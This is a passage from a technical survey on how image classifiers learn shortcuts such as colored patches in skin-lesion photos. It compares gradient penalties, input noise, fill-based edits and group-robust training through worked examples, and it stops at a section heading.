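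This S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, is about 0.00005 at *x* = 0 and 0.99995 at *x* = 1, so adding the patch changes the output by almost 1. Its slope is 20*f*(1 − *f*), or about 0.0009 at both points. Even with a weight of 1,000, a penalty on the squared slope adds less than 0.001 to the loss. Nearly all the change happens around *x* = 0.5, where the slope reaches 5 but there are no training images.

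Weak noise has little effect here either. With σ = 0.1, it moves *x* past the midpoint only when a draw is at least five standard deviations from zero, about once in 3.5 million draws. Replacement can change *x* from 0 to 1. If *x* always matches the label and the developer replaces it with a coin toss, half of the examples get the wrong value, and the cross-entropy on each of those is about 10. The average loss is then about 5, compared with 0.69 for a network that always predicts 50 percent.

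Training with noise can produce this curve. Suppose *x* is the network's only input and always equals the label, and training adds normally distributed noise with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the best possible output is 1/(1 + exp(−(*x* − 0.5)/σ²)). At σ² = 0.05 (σ ≈ 0.22), this is the function above. The outputs for an absent and a present patch still differ by 0.76 with σ = 0.5, and by 0.24 with σ = 1. If the input also contains an imperfect core feature, the patch still contributes the same amount to the log-odds.

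The penalty of Ross and colleagues is harder to fool, because it uses log-probabilities. The log-odds in this example are 20(*x* − 0.5), which have a slope of 20 everywhere, so their penalty is large at both points. But a flat response can also arise earlier in the network. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Two such units can give the log-odds

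*z*(*x*) = 50 max(0, *x* − 0.4) − 50 max(0, *x* − 0.6) − 5

This function is −5 at *x* = 0 and 5 at *x* = 1, and its slope is zero at both points. Any penalty on the gradient at the training images is therefore zero, even though the patch moves the predicted probability from 0.7 to 99.3 percent.

Replacement can also miss a network's dependence on a shortcut. The function 4*x*(1 − *x*) is 0 at both *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, so swapping one value for the other doesn't change the output, but its slopes there are 4 and −4. A network that responded to patch strength this way would ignore a normal patch but respond to a faded one. If the developer replaces patches only with clean skin or other full-strength patches, a gradient penalty or some noise can catch this dependence.

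A penalty could also use integrated gradients, an attribution that averages the derivatives along a path from a baseline image to the real one. Along a path from *x* = 0 to *x* = 1, the average slope equals the total change in output, so this attribution reflects the patch's effect. But it needs a suitable baseline, here an image of the same lesion without the patch. When Heo and colleagues penalized integrated gradients on their half-image decoys, average accuracy was 26.7 percent, compared with 72.5 percent when they penalized plain gradients.

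### What a gradient reveals about the rest of the function

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how much an explanation at one point reveals about a function elsewhere. They start with all the functions in some class that give the observed output at that point, then keep only those that also have the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if this step lowers the set's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well its functions can fit random labels.

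For the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1, the gradient at a point is not informative. The proof is that any function in the class can be changed in a tiny neighborhood of the point to give it the required gradient, without changing its values on a sample of other points. The result also holds for functions that stay close to a straight line, because tiny, steep wiggles can give them any gradient. Decision trees are an extreme case because their output is constant between splits, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, whichever features the tree uses.

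Gradients become informative when the functions have low slopes and curvature. Günther and colleagues also show that an explanation can become informative if it holds throughout a neighborhood, which supports the wider penalties of Ghitu and colleagues. These results are for tabular data and describe which functions are possible, not which training is likely to find. A sufficiently flexible network could satisfy the penalty by flattening its response near each training image and leaving it unchanged elsewhere.

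The patch example shows why curvature matters. If the slope is zero at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 and the curvature (the size of the second derivative) never exceeds *H*, the output can change by at most *H*/4 between them. A change of 1 therefore requires a curvature of at least 4, and the sigmoid's curvature reaches about 38. If a developer could keep the curvature well below 4, the gradient penalty would be effective for whole patches, but the network could no longer respond sharply.

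### Confident and uncertain predictions

Even when the noise is weak, the penalty it induces differs from that of Ross and colleagues. With two classes, both depend on the squared gradient of the log-odds *z* inside the mask, *G* = Σᵢ *m*ᵢ(∂*z*/∂*x*ᵢ)², but weight it differently. The noise penalty is (σ²/2)*p*(1 − *p*)*G*, because *p*(1 − *p*) is the second derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to *z*. The penalty of Ross and colleagues is λ(1 − 2*p*)²*G*, because the summed log-probabilities have derivative 1 − 2*p* with respect to *z*. The noise penalty does not depend on the label, as Wager and colleagues point out for logistic regression.

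For comparison, the table also includes the gradient of the loss itself, which Ross penalized over whole images as a defense against adversarial examples.

| Probability given to the correct class | Weak noise: *p*(1 − *p*) | Summed log-probabilities: (1 − 2*p*)² | Gradient of the loss: (1 − *p*)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
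| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.96 | 0.0001 |

*Each entry is the factor that multiplies G. Here p is the probability of the correct class.*

No single noise level can match the log-probability penalty on every image. At *p* = 0.99, the formulas agree only if σ² is about 194λ. With the usual λ of 1,000, σ would be about 440, which is far too large for the noise formula to be valid.

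When a network is confident, relying more on the shortcut can lower the noise penalty while raising the log-probability penalty. Suppose that the shortcut is −1 or 1, always matches the label, and contributes *v* times its value to the log-odds. If the network uses no other feature, the noise penalty is proportional to *v*²*p*(1 − *p*). This expression peaks at 0.44 near *v* = 2.4 and then falls, reaching 0.0045 at *v* = 10. The log-probability penalty keeps growing and is about 100 at *v* = 10.

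Noise has more effect than the log-probability penalty when predictions are uncertain. A patch can easily change the decision on a borderline lesion, but at *p* = 0.5 that image adds nothing to the log-probability penalty. Predictions also tend to be uncertain early in training, so noise acts from the start, while the log-probability penalty takes effect as the network becomes confident.

With *K* classes, the derivative of the summed log-probabilities is *K* times the difference between the plain average of the classes' score derivatives and their average weighted by the predicted probabilities. Suppose a network gives 3 and 8 equal probability, and a masked pixel raises the score for 3 and lowers the score for 8 by the same amount. Both averages are zero, so the gradient penalty is zero too. Noise still has an effect, because its penalty is the weighted variance of those derivatives, which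 is not zero here.

However, the noise formula is misleading for large changes. With *v* = 10 and σ = 1, it gives an added loss of about 0.002, but the exact figure is about 0.9 because some draws reverse the sign of the shortcut. Helmbold and Long (2014), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, found a similar discrepancy in linear classifiers trained with features randomly set to zero. The second-order formula implies that the penalty fades exponentially as predictions become more confident, but their analysis of the exact penalty indicates that it does not fade.

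Helmbold and Long also prove that this penalty stays below log 2, or about 0.69, for a classifier that uses only one feature, however large its weight, because setting the feature to zero only leaves the classifier undecided. Giving the feature the opposite value makes the classifier confidently wrong, with a loss of about 10 when *v* = 10. Replacing a region with one from the other class therefore penalizes heavy reliance on it much more than blanking the region out does.

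Camuto and colleagues expect the formula to work best early in training, especially in wide networks, which behave almost linearly then. On a text task with 22,000 features, Wager and colleagues found that for most of training the formula tracked the exact penalty for randomly dropping features, but it became slightly less accurate as the model grew very confident.

The choice of weighting may matter less in practice than the table suggests. Ross also tried penalizing only the log-probability of the predicted class. With two classes, this penalty's weighting factor is (1 − *p*)², which is close to zero for confident predictions, but the results were comparable and only slightly less stable.

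### Pixels that change together

A patch changes thousands of pixels in a consistent way, while independent noise pushes each one in a random direction. Suppose that a patch covers 5,000 pixels and raises each by 0.5, and that the log-odds rise by 0.001 per unit of change in each pixel. Adding the patch raises the log-odds by 2.5, enough to turn a probability of 50 percent into 92 percent. Independent noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves the log-odds by only 0.035. The squared derivatives add up to just 0.005, so a gradient penalty with a modest weight is small too. Both methods can therefore miss a large patch effect even when the log-odds are linear in the pixels and have no flat regions.

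Wager and colleagues write the noise penalty in terms of the variance the noise causes in the model's score, so it also covers correlated noise. If a patch changes each pixel *i* by *d*ᵢ, a developer could add this whole pattern at a random strength with mean zero and variance τ². The log-odds then have variance τ²(Σᵢ *d*ᵢ ∂*z*/∂*x*ᵢ)², which measures the response to the whole patch. A gradient penalty could use the same expression. But a developer who knows how the patch changes each pixel can also paste it in or remove it, which tests the full change.

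### Noise within the range of a pixel

In the linear example with inputs of −1 and 1, a shortcut filling half a digit image required noise with σ near 19. Real pixel values are bounded, however. A value kept between −1 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 1, and it reaches 1 only when it is −1 or 1 with equal probability, which amounts to replacing the pixel with its minimum or maximum, chosen at random.

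Many programs clip noisy pixels to the allowed range, which breaks another of Bishop's assumptions, that the noise has mean zero. If a pixel is at its maximum, clipping cancels every upward change and keeps the downward ones, so the average value falls by about 0.4σ. The first-order term in the expansion therefore remains. For weak noise, this term is larger than the gradient penalty, because it is proportional to σ and the penalty is proportional to σ².

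Without clipping, the network trains on pixel values outside the range that cameras record. Heo and colleagues tried region noise with σ up to 2. In the linear example, σ = 2 would leave 91 percent of the weight on a shortcut that fills half the image. Stronger noise would also be easy to recognize, so if clean images stay in the training set, as in Avg-Ex, a flexible network could learn to use the region only when it looks clean.

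### Training sets that a network fits exactly

The noise penalty is an average over all possible noise draws, but training uses a limited number. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (2021) finds that Gaussian input noise has the same effect as a weighted ridge penalty as the number of noise samples goes to infinity. Noise also moves the interpolation threshold, the point where a model is just large enough to fit every training example exactly.

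With too few noise draws, a linear model can fit every noisy copy exactly and still use the shortcut. Suppose the mask covers 5,000 pixels and the developer makes 1,000 noisy copies once, before training. The noise in a copy leaves the model's output unchanged if the weighted sum of the noise is zero, which puts one condition on the weights. A thousand such conditions leave at least 4,000 independent ways to choose weights on the masked pixels, and nearly all of those choices make the model respond to the patch.

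Drawing fresh noise each time an image is used adds more conditions as training goes on. An explicit penalty avoids the problem from the start by covering every masked derivative at once. Making replacement copies in advance carries a similar risk, since a large network can memorize them just as it memorizes the rare groups in reweighting.

### Two theorems about smoothness

Heo and colleagues use a simplified regression problem to argue that gradient penalties need a smooth model. The input has a core feature *x*₁ and a shortcut *x*₂, and the model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that training data narrows down. The similarity between two inputs determines how closely their outputs are related:

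*k*(*x*, *x*′) = exp(−(*x*₁ − *x*₁′)²/(2θ₁²) − (*x*₂ − *x*₂′)²/(2θ₂²))

The length scales θ₁ and θ₂ set how far apart two inputs can be and still have similar outputs, so long ones give smooth functions. Both 1/θ₁² and 1/θ₂² follow a Gamma distribution with parameters α and β and mean α/β, so a small α/β tends to give long length scales and strong smoothing.

Theorem 1 represents the gradient penalty by an additional observation at each training point, that the derivative with respect to *x*₂ is zero. It states that

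*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂ + δ) − *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) ≥ (2δα/β) Θ(*x*₁²*x*₂⁶ + δ*x*₁²*x*₂⁵)

where Θ gives the order of growth without the constants. On this account, changing the shortcut by δ still changes the output by an amount proportional to δ, and only a small α/β can suppress it.

Theorem 2 covers robust training, meaning training on perturbed inputs. It is the upper limit behind the earlier case for varied edits:

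|*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂ + δ) − *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂)| ≤ 2*C*(α/β)Δ*M*

Here *M* is the largest value of *f*, and Δ is the largest distance along *x*₂ from any possible input to the nearest training point. *C* is the corresponding largest distance to the nearest input on which training reached a low loss. If training covers the whole range of the shortcut, *C* is zero and the output cannot change, even if the function is otherwise rough.

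Both proofs have gaps. The proof of Theorem 1 averages over the length scales but treats some coefficients that depend on them as fixed. It also multiplies inequalities by those coefficients, which would reverse the inequalities if the coefficients were negative. The constants hidden in Θ must depend on the labels, because if every label is zero, the fitted function is zero everywhere and doesn't change. The proof also assumes that δ is much smaller than the distance along *x*₂ to every training point. The slope limit behind Theorem 2 similarly ignores possible negative terms. The theorems are therefore more useful as an explanation of the idea than as exact limits.

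They also don't show that robust training beats a gradient penalty at equal smoothness. Both bounds contain α/β, so smoothing helps in either case. Theorem 2 assumes good coverage, but a search limited to changes of size κ covers only inputs near the training images.

Heo and colleagues give another version for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. If the masked gradients are zero at every training point, the change in output away from a training point is at most of order (‖*w*‖² + ‖*b*‖²)‖Δ*x*‖, where *w* and *b* are the weights into and out of the hidden layer. The active units' responses to the masked pixels cancel at the training image, but a large change switches some units on or off, so the responses no longer cancel. Because the result is an upper bound, it shows that small weights are enough to keep the change small, but not that they are necessary.

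The earlier pair of ReLU units shows how weight decay helps. The squared weights of the two units add up to at least 200, while a single unit that raises the log-odds steadily from −5 to 5 needs only 20. Weight decay therefore favors the steady response, whose slope the gradient penalty can detect.

### The cost of smoothing

In a small experiment, Heo and colleagues trained a three-layer network on points in a plane, where only the horizontal coordinate should matter. With a gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundary between the classes was nearly vertical at every training point but curved in between, so moving a point vertically could still change its predicted class. With a weight decay of 1, the boundary became vertical throughout. IBP-Ex, which bounds the output over a range of inputs, gave a nearly vertical boundary without weight decay. The experiment shows that a gradient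 penalty can fail this way in a trained network, but not how common the failure is.

Weight decay smooths the model's response to the core feature as well as to the shortcut. In a Gaussian process, a developer could give only the shortcut a long length scale, but Heo and colleagues point out that deep networks have no separate smoothness setting for each input. They also found that the gradient penalty can smooth the whole model. For instance, multiplying all the log-odds by 0.1 cuts *G* by a factor of 100 without changing any predicted class. The summed log-probability penalty falls even further, because the predictions also move toward 50 percent.

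Measurements on the half-image decoys fit this account. The median size of the gradient on the decoy was 0.0023 with the gradient penalty and 6.7 with IBP-Ex. But as a fraction of the gradient on the digit, it was 0.26 with the penalty and 0.05 with IBP-Ex. The penalty had nearly eliminated the response to the decoy in absolute terms, but it had also weakened the response to the digit. Combining the two methods made both measures low and gave far higher accuracy than either alone. On photographs of plant leaves, the penalized network's attributions fell on the leaf but covered only a small part of it, which Heo and colleagues also explained by over-smoothing.

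None of this proves that deep networks usually still respond to a shortcut between training images. The theorems concern two inputs and a fixed measure of similarity, while a deep network learns its own features, and gradient descent may rarely find functions that are flat at the training images but not between them. On the original decoy digits, the gradient penalty restored baseline accuracy even though the squares took random shades at test time, so its effect extended well beyond tiny changes to the input. Heo and colleagues built their larger decoy because every method did equally well on an earlier version.

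On the lesion images, they filled the entire patches in benign photographs with the average color. Accuracy on these photographs fell from 99.0 to 62.2 percent for PGD-Ex, which searches for the worst perturbation within a limit, and from 98.5 to 81.6 percent for IBP-Ex. The results varied by about 17 points between runs, so it is uncertain which method is better, but neither made the networks reliably robust to losing the whole patch.

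## How edits go wrong through fill artifacts, missed shortcuts and changed labels

Heo and colleagues filled the patches in benign photographs with the average color, and accuracy fell. Part of the drop may have come from the fill itself, because a flat ellipse of that color doesn't resemble anything in an ordinary photograph. A model trained on filled images can also learn the fill as a new shortcut. Edits can leave other shortcuts in place, or damage the core feature while the image keeps its old label.

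### When the fill predicts the label

If a developer paints every colored patch in the lesion images gray, the resulting gray ellipses predict the label exactly as well as the patches did. The label of a random image from this collection has an entropy of 0.515 bits. Knowing whether the image has a patch, or a gray ellipse after the edit, reduces that entropy by 0.095 bits.

The harm depends on whether the clinic's software applies the same fill to new photographs. If it does, a photograph of a cancer beside a patch will contain the ellipse that the network learned to associate with benign lesions. If it doesn't, the network has to process colored patches, which the edits removed from its training images.

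The outline of a fill can reveal much more than its presence. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, studied a common test of attribution methods, which removes the pixels with the highest scores, retrains the classifier and measures the drop in accuracy. They split the class information in a filled image *x*′ into three parts, where *C* is the class, *M* is the mask and *I* is mutual information:

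*I*(*x*′; *C*) = *I*(*x*′; *C* | *M*) + *I*(*M*; *C*) − *I*(*M*; *C* | *x*′)

The first part is the information in the pixels once the mask is known. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third, which is subtracted, is the information the mask would add for someone who already has the filled image. If the fill is a recognizable constant, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the third part is zero and nothing offsets the leak in the second.

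Rong and colleagues measured the leak by training a network on the masks alone. It reached almost 80 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 85 percent for a network trained on the full images. A second small network identified the pixels filled with a constant value with almost no errors.

These masks came from attribution maps, which tend to trace the object, so they leak more information about the class than masks of colored patches would. A patch mask leaks this information through its presence, and through its size, shape or position if those differ between classes. A mask around a bird is closer to the masks in the experiment because it follows the bird's outline.

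Rong and colleagues replaced the constant with a fill that is harder to detect. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbors, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbor and 1/12 for each diagonal one, plus a little random noise. Since neighboring pixels may be missing too, the method solves for all of them together. They ranked eight attribution methods in two ways, by removing the most important pixels first and by removing the least important first. The rank correlation between the two rankings rose from −0.01 with a constant fill to 0.61 with the new one. However, filling a patch that covers a tenth of a photograph would still leave a suspiciously smooth area.

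Researchers still take precautions against this leak. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses Rong and colleagues' fill for that reason. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) avoids fills by adding a mark to each image and then restoring the original pixels. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) does something similar with composite pictures of cars, where the background beneath an added object is still available. Both methods require a version of the image without the shortcut, which nobody has for a patient photographed with a patch.

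### Fills that confuse a trained network

A fill unrelated to the label can also change predictions. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares in photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. As they removed more squares, a ResNet-50's predictions shifted toward a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. By the time a quarter of the image was black, most predictions had little to do with the object. This happened even when they removed the least relevant squares first, so the black squares did more damage than the loss of the pixels they covered. Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias.

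Retraining the ResNet with half of the squares removed at random made its predictions much more stable. Another solution is to use a vision transformer, which cuts an image into squares and processes them as a set. A program can drop some of the squares without replacing them, and the transformer that Jain and colleagues tested usually kept its original prediction when squares were dropped. This does not stop a leak, though, because each remaining square carries a code for its position, and a network could still learn that a gap in a certain place means "benign".

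A network trained only on images with a filled region may also do badly on unedited photographs, and its training doesn't control how it responds to the original patch. Keeping some unedited images in the training set reduces this risk, but the network can still learn the shortcut from them.

### Diagnoses from images without a lesion

In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto and colleagues (2019) trained networks to classify skin lesions from images with progressively more information removed. A network trained on images with no information about the lesion was still more accurate than a benchmark based on dermatologists' performance. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) describes the most severe removal, in which a black box covers the lesion and hides at least 70 percent of the image.

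A rectangle does not trace the edge of the lesion, so the outline is unlikely to explain this result. The remaining strip of skin and the borders of the photograph must have predicted the diagnosis. According to *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023), the 2020 ISIC images contain hair, black frames, rulers, pen marks and drops of gel, and earlier work had found that frames and ruler marks correlate strongly with the diagnosis. A developer who removes only the colored patches therefore leaves other shortcuts in the images.

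The opposite edit keeps the lesion and blanks everything else. Nunnari and colleagues (2021) describe it as a way to remove artifacts such as surgical ink, which can mislead commercial diagnostic systems. Because every image is blanked this way, a classifier can't use the presence of a fill to tell the classes apart. It can still use the fill's outline, which shows the lesion's shape, a legitimate diagnostic feature. The edit also discards any useful information in the surrounding skin, and it depends on a program that finds lesions equally well in both classes.

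### Matching the edits across classes

The basic remedy is to edit both classes at the same rate. In the ISIC collection, 46.5 percent of the benign images have a patch. If a developer fills those patches, filling ellipses in 46.5 percent of the malignant images, about 1,165, makes the presence of an ellipse uninformative about the class. The new ellipses should match real patches in size, shape and position and avoid the lesion. Editing every image achieves the same balance.

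If a developer pastes patches only into malignant photographs, the network could learn to treat a hard edge or mismatched lighting as a sign of cancer. Pasting patches into both benign and malignant photographs in the same way removes that clue and keeps real patches in the training set, so the network learns to handle them.

Shuffling the pixels inside the mask does not replace matching, because the scrambled patch still has bright colors that appear only beside benign lesions. Swapping in the same region from another image looks more natural, but it can leave a seam, which becomes another shortcut if it appears in only one class.

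This helps to explain why crude fills worked so well for Roder and Schweighofer, who pasted each bird onto the filled background of a randomly chosen image. The traces left by a clumsy fill might reveal which bird was removed, but they don't help predict the label of the bird pasted in. Fill quality matters much less when such traces are independent of the label.

### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

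Even a perfect edit changes only the shortcut it targets. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, point out that most benchmarks contain a single shortcut while real images contain several. They built UrbanCars, a dataset in which a network must distinguish city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each image also has a background and an extra object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, and each matches the car's class 95 percent of the time. The two shortcuts are independent within each class, so both contradict the label in only 20 of the 8,000 training images (0.25 percent).

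Ordinary training gave 97.6 percent accuracy on data like the training set. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy when one or both shortcuts contradict the label.

| Training | Background contradicts | Object contradicts | Both contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO, labels for both shortcuts | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
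| Group DRO, object labels only | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

With background labels alone, Group DRO nearly eliminated the accuracy drop from a misleading background but more than doubled the drop from a misleading object. Using object labels alone had the reverse effect. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole, where hitting one mole makes another pop up. In both cases, accuracy still improved on the hardest images, where both shortcuts mislead, so worst-group accuracy rose even though accuracy fell for another group.

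Li and colleagues report the same effect for edits, but the evidence is weaker. On UrbanCars, an augmentation that removed the reliance on the object increased the background loss only from 15.3 to 16.0 points. They also found that many ImageNet training images of cartons have a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to the test images increased accuracy on cartons by 30 points for a ResNet-50, and by 36 points for one trained with either altered textures or altered backgrounds. ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so the six-point difference amounts to three images.

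Last Layer Ensemble, a proposed remedy, trains a separate last layer for each kind of edit, so that no single layer has to fit edits that interfere with each other. Another layer estimates which kind of change a new image shows and weights the outputs accordingly. The developer needs to know every shortcut but doesn't have to label each image.

### An additive rule for missed shortcuts

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the effect with a linear model. The core feature matches the label with probability *p*, and shortcut *j* matches it with probability *ρ*ⱼ. The features are independent given the label, and the two classes are equally common. An edit "covers" a shortcut if it replaces the shortcut's value with a coin toss in every training image.

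For logistic regression with unlimited data, the strength of each feature is its log-odds:

*s*꜀ = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for the core, and *s*ⱼ = log(*ρ*ⱼ/(1 − *ρ*ⱼ)) for shortcut *j*

Covered shortcuts get a weight of zero. For an image whose core feature agrees with the label, the classifier's margin is

*M* = *s*꜀ + (sum of *s*ⱼ over uncovered shortcuts that agree with the label) − (sum of *s*ⱼ over uncovered shortcuts that contradict it)

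The classifier is right exactly when *M* is positive. The same rule holds for the maximum-margin classifier, where each feature's strength is its squared size.

Take a core feature that is right 95 percent of the time, a strong shortcut at 96 percent and a weak one at 85 percent. Their strengths are log 19 = 2.94, log 24 = 3.18 and log 5.67 = 1.73. The margins are then:

| Shortcuts that contradict the label | No edits | Weak shortcut covered | Strong shortcut covered | Both covered |
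|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.86 | 6.12 | 4.68 | 2.94 |
| Weak only | 4.39 | 6.12 | 1.21 | 2.94 |
| Strong only | 1.50 | −0.23 | 4.68 | 2.94 |
| Both | −1.97 | −0.23 | 1.21 | 2.94 |

Without edits, the classifier gets only the last group wrong. Covering the weak shortcut makes it misclassify the "strong only" group, whose margin falls from 1.50 to −0.23. It had classified those images correctly because the core feature and the weak shortcut together outweighed the strong shortcut. The weight on the strong shortcut has not changed, but the core feature alone does not outweigh it.

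Covering the strong shortcut instead lets the model classify every group correctly, even though the weak shortcut keeps its full weight. In general, covering only some shortcuts is enough if the core feature is stronger than all the uncovered ones combined. A developer who can make only a few kinds of edit should therefore start with the strongest shortcuts. Alavi also proves that the lowest margin of any group rises with each shortcut covered. Here it rises from −1.97 to −0.23 when the weak shortcut is covered, and to 1.21 when the strong one is. Covering another shortcut can hurt particular groups, but it can't lower the worst-group accuracy.

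The rule assumes the developer edits every image. If only half the images get the coin toss, the strong shortcut still agrees with the label in 73 percent of the training set, which gives it a strength of 0.99. With the weak shortcut uncovered, the lowest margin then falls from 1.21 to 0.22.

### Edits that damage the core feature

Some edits change what the label describes. An image generator might repaint the bird along with the background, or a fill might hide the irregular edge of a melanoma. Developers often use a program to check edits, and this program sometimes accepts a bad one. In Alavi's model, a share *δ* of the accepted edits reverse the core feature while the old label stays. The core feature then agrees with the label less often, with probability *p*(1 − *δ*) + (1 − *p*)*δ*. All groups stay correct as long as *δ* is below

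*δ*\* = (*p* − σ(*R*)) / (2*p* − 1)

where *R* is the combined strength of the uncovered shortcuts and σ(*R*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*R*)) turns it back into a probability.

When only the strong shortcut is covered in the example, σ(*R*) is 0.85, so the tolerated share is (0.95 − 0.85)/0.90, or about 11 percent. At that share, the bad edits reduce the core feature's agreement with the label to 85 percent, the same as the weak shortcut's. When both shortcuts are covered, σ(0) is 0.5 and the tolerated share rises to 50 percent.

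Unequal classes reduce these tolerances, because the classifier also learns to favor the common class. If the classes were as unequal as in the ISIC images, where 11.5 percent are malignant, the margin of every malignant image would fall by 2.04. Covering only the strong shortcut would no longer be enough, because the lowest margin it leaves is 1.21. Covering both shortcuts would still work, but the tolerated share of bad edits would fall from 50 percent to about 7 percent.

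Developers can estimate the share of accepted edits that are bad by inspecting a random sample. If a sample of 50 contains no bad edits, the true share is below 5.8 percent with 95 percent confidence. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 3 percent takes a sample of 99 with no bad edits.

If a network fits every training image, a single bad edit can make it rely on a shortcut that the edits missed. Suppose the core feature and the missed shortcut both match the label in every original image, but in one edited image the core feature points to the wrong class while the shortcut still matches the label. Only the shortcut then fits every image, and Alavi proves that the maximum-margin classifier can ignore the core feature completely. In a simulation, one bad edit among 1,000 examples brought worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Regularization helps. A genuine image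 in which the missed shortcut contradicts the label also helps, because the shortcut then no longer fits every image.

### Exact edits and generated edits

To test the theory on real networks, Alavi trained a ResNet-18 to tell cats from dogs in small photographs with four added shortcuts: a corner patch, a color tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut matched the label 95 percent of the time. Ordinary training gave 99.2 percent accuracy on similar data and 0.0 percent in the worst group. Covering all four shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9 percent, close to the roughly 73 percent the network could reach from the animals alone.

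Covering one more shortcut changed a group's accuracy significantly in 72.5 percent of the cases tested, and 97.6 percent of those changes went in the predicted direction. Accuracy dropped by 32.7 points on average when the newly covered shortcut agreed with the label and an uncovered one contradicted it. The one prediction that failed was that accuracy would not change in groups whose contradicting shortcuts were all covered already. Their accuracy fell by 8.5 points, because in some of those pictures the network had labeled the animal correctly only with the help of the remaining shortcuts.

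A second experiment used real photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, with a stock-photo watermark as another shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 66.5 percent with ordinary training, 93.4 with only the background covered, 85.8 with only the watermark covered and 98.2 with both covered. Covering the background had the small side effect of lowering accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 percent on pictures where only the watermark was misleading.

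Bad edits, in which Alavi pasted in a bird of the other class but kept the old label, did more harm. With only the background covered, making 5 percent of the edits bad cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4 to 63.4 percent. The original formula had put the tolerated share at 10 percent. After this failure, Alavi derived a version for unequal classes, which gives 3 percent. A consistency loss made the problem worse because it forces the same output for the original and edited images, even when a bad edit has made them show different birds. With both shortcuts covered and 10 percent bad edits, adding this loss lowered worst-group accuracy from 96.9 to 85.9 percent. In the cat and dog experiment, accuracy fell gradually as bad edits increased, without the sharp threshold of the linear model.

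Alavi then compared edits with methods that use group labels. Exact edits swap the separate layers used to assemble a benchmark's pictures. Generated edits come from an image editor that follows text instructions, and other models check the results.

| Training | Birds with watermark | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
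| Ordinary training | 66.5 | 74.1 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 55.1 | 34.1 |
| Exact edits | 98.2 | 94.0 | 94.1 | – | – | – |
| Generated edits | 78.9 | 80.0 | 72.0 | 42.8 | 73.2 | 46.5 |
| Group DRO | 85.6 | 86.3 | 80.5 | 87.6 | 80.1 | 40.2 |
| DFR | 89.6 | 92.2 | 86.9 | 89.9 | 71.9 | 44.1 |

*Worst-group accuracy in percent. In Spawrious, the shortcut is the location. Each class has one usual location in the one-to-one version and two in the many-to-many version.*

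Exact edits performed best on all three benchmarks where they were possible. But these benchmarks use composite images, so the edits could use the same kind of parts as the originals. The edits' lead over DFR on Waterbirds is under two points, and Alavi did not tune any of the methods separately. Group DRO also scored more than four points lower on Waterbirds in Alavi's comparison than in the one by Jo and colleagues.

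Generated edits improved on ordinary training in five of the six tests but beat both group-label methods in only one. They rarely damaged the object, altering at most 0.3 percent of it on the benchmarks with exact masks. Edits usually failed by changing too little, and only 14 to 43 percent of the accepted ones changed the background to the other type. On CelebA, the checks rejected the direct gender edits and the method brought no improvement. Alavi also tried training a network to produce its own edits, but it painted over the object, and the program meant to catch this accepted 79 to 92 percent of the results.

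### What edited text adds

Joshi and He studied edits that change the label on purpose, with the edited text given the new label. Alavi cites them as evidence that edits can change the label by accident, but the fault they found is that people tend to edit only a few core features.

In their linear model, training on such incomplete edits can be worse than using no edits if the edited features carry less than about 77 percent of the core signal, measured as the squared length of its mean. Joshi and He found the same problem in judging how two sentences relate. They trained one model on edits that insert words and another on unedited examples, using 1,400 examples for each. The model trained on insertions was more accurate on new insertions, at 79.3 percent compared with 74.9 percent, but less accurate on edits that add or remove a negation, at 55.0 percent compared with 69.3 percent.

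The edits also strengthened an existing shortcut. People often turned a sentence into a contradiction by adding a word such as "not", which made negation an even better predictor of the contradiction label. Training on the edited text lowered accuracy on two sets of examples where negation does not mean contradiction, from 57.5 to 49.6 percent on one and from 63.3 to 55.7 percent on the other.

Using more kinds of edit helped even with the same amount of data, but the advantage over unedited text disappeared above about 2,000 examples. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reached a similar conclusion and found that edited text could make models less robust to difficult examples. For images, the lesson applies mainly to edits of the core feature. For example, making every benign lesion look malignant by roughening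 its border would teach a network to rely on borders and neglect color.

### Which faults also affect penalties

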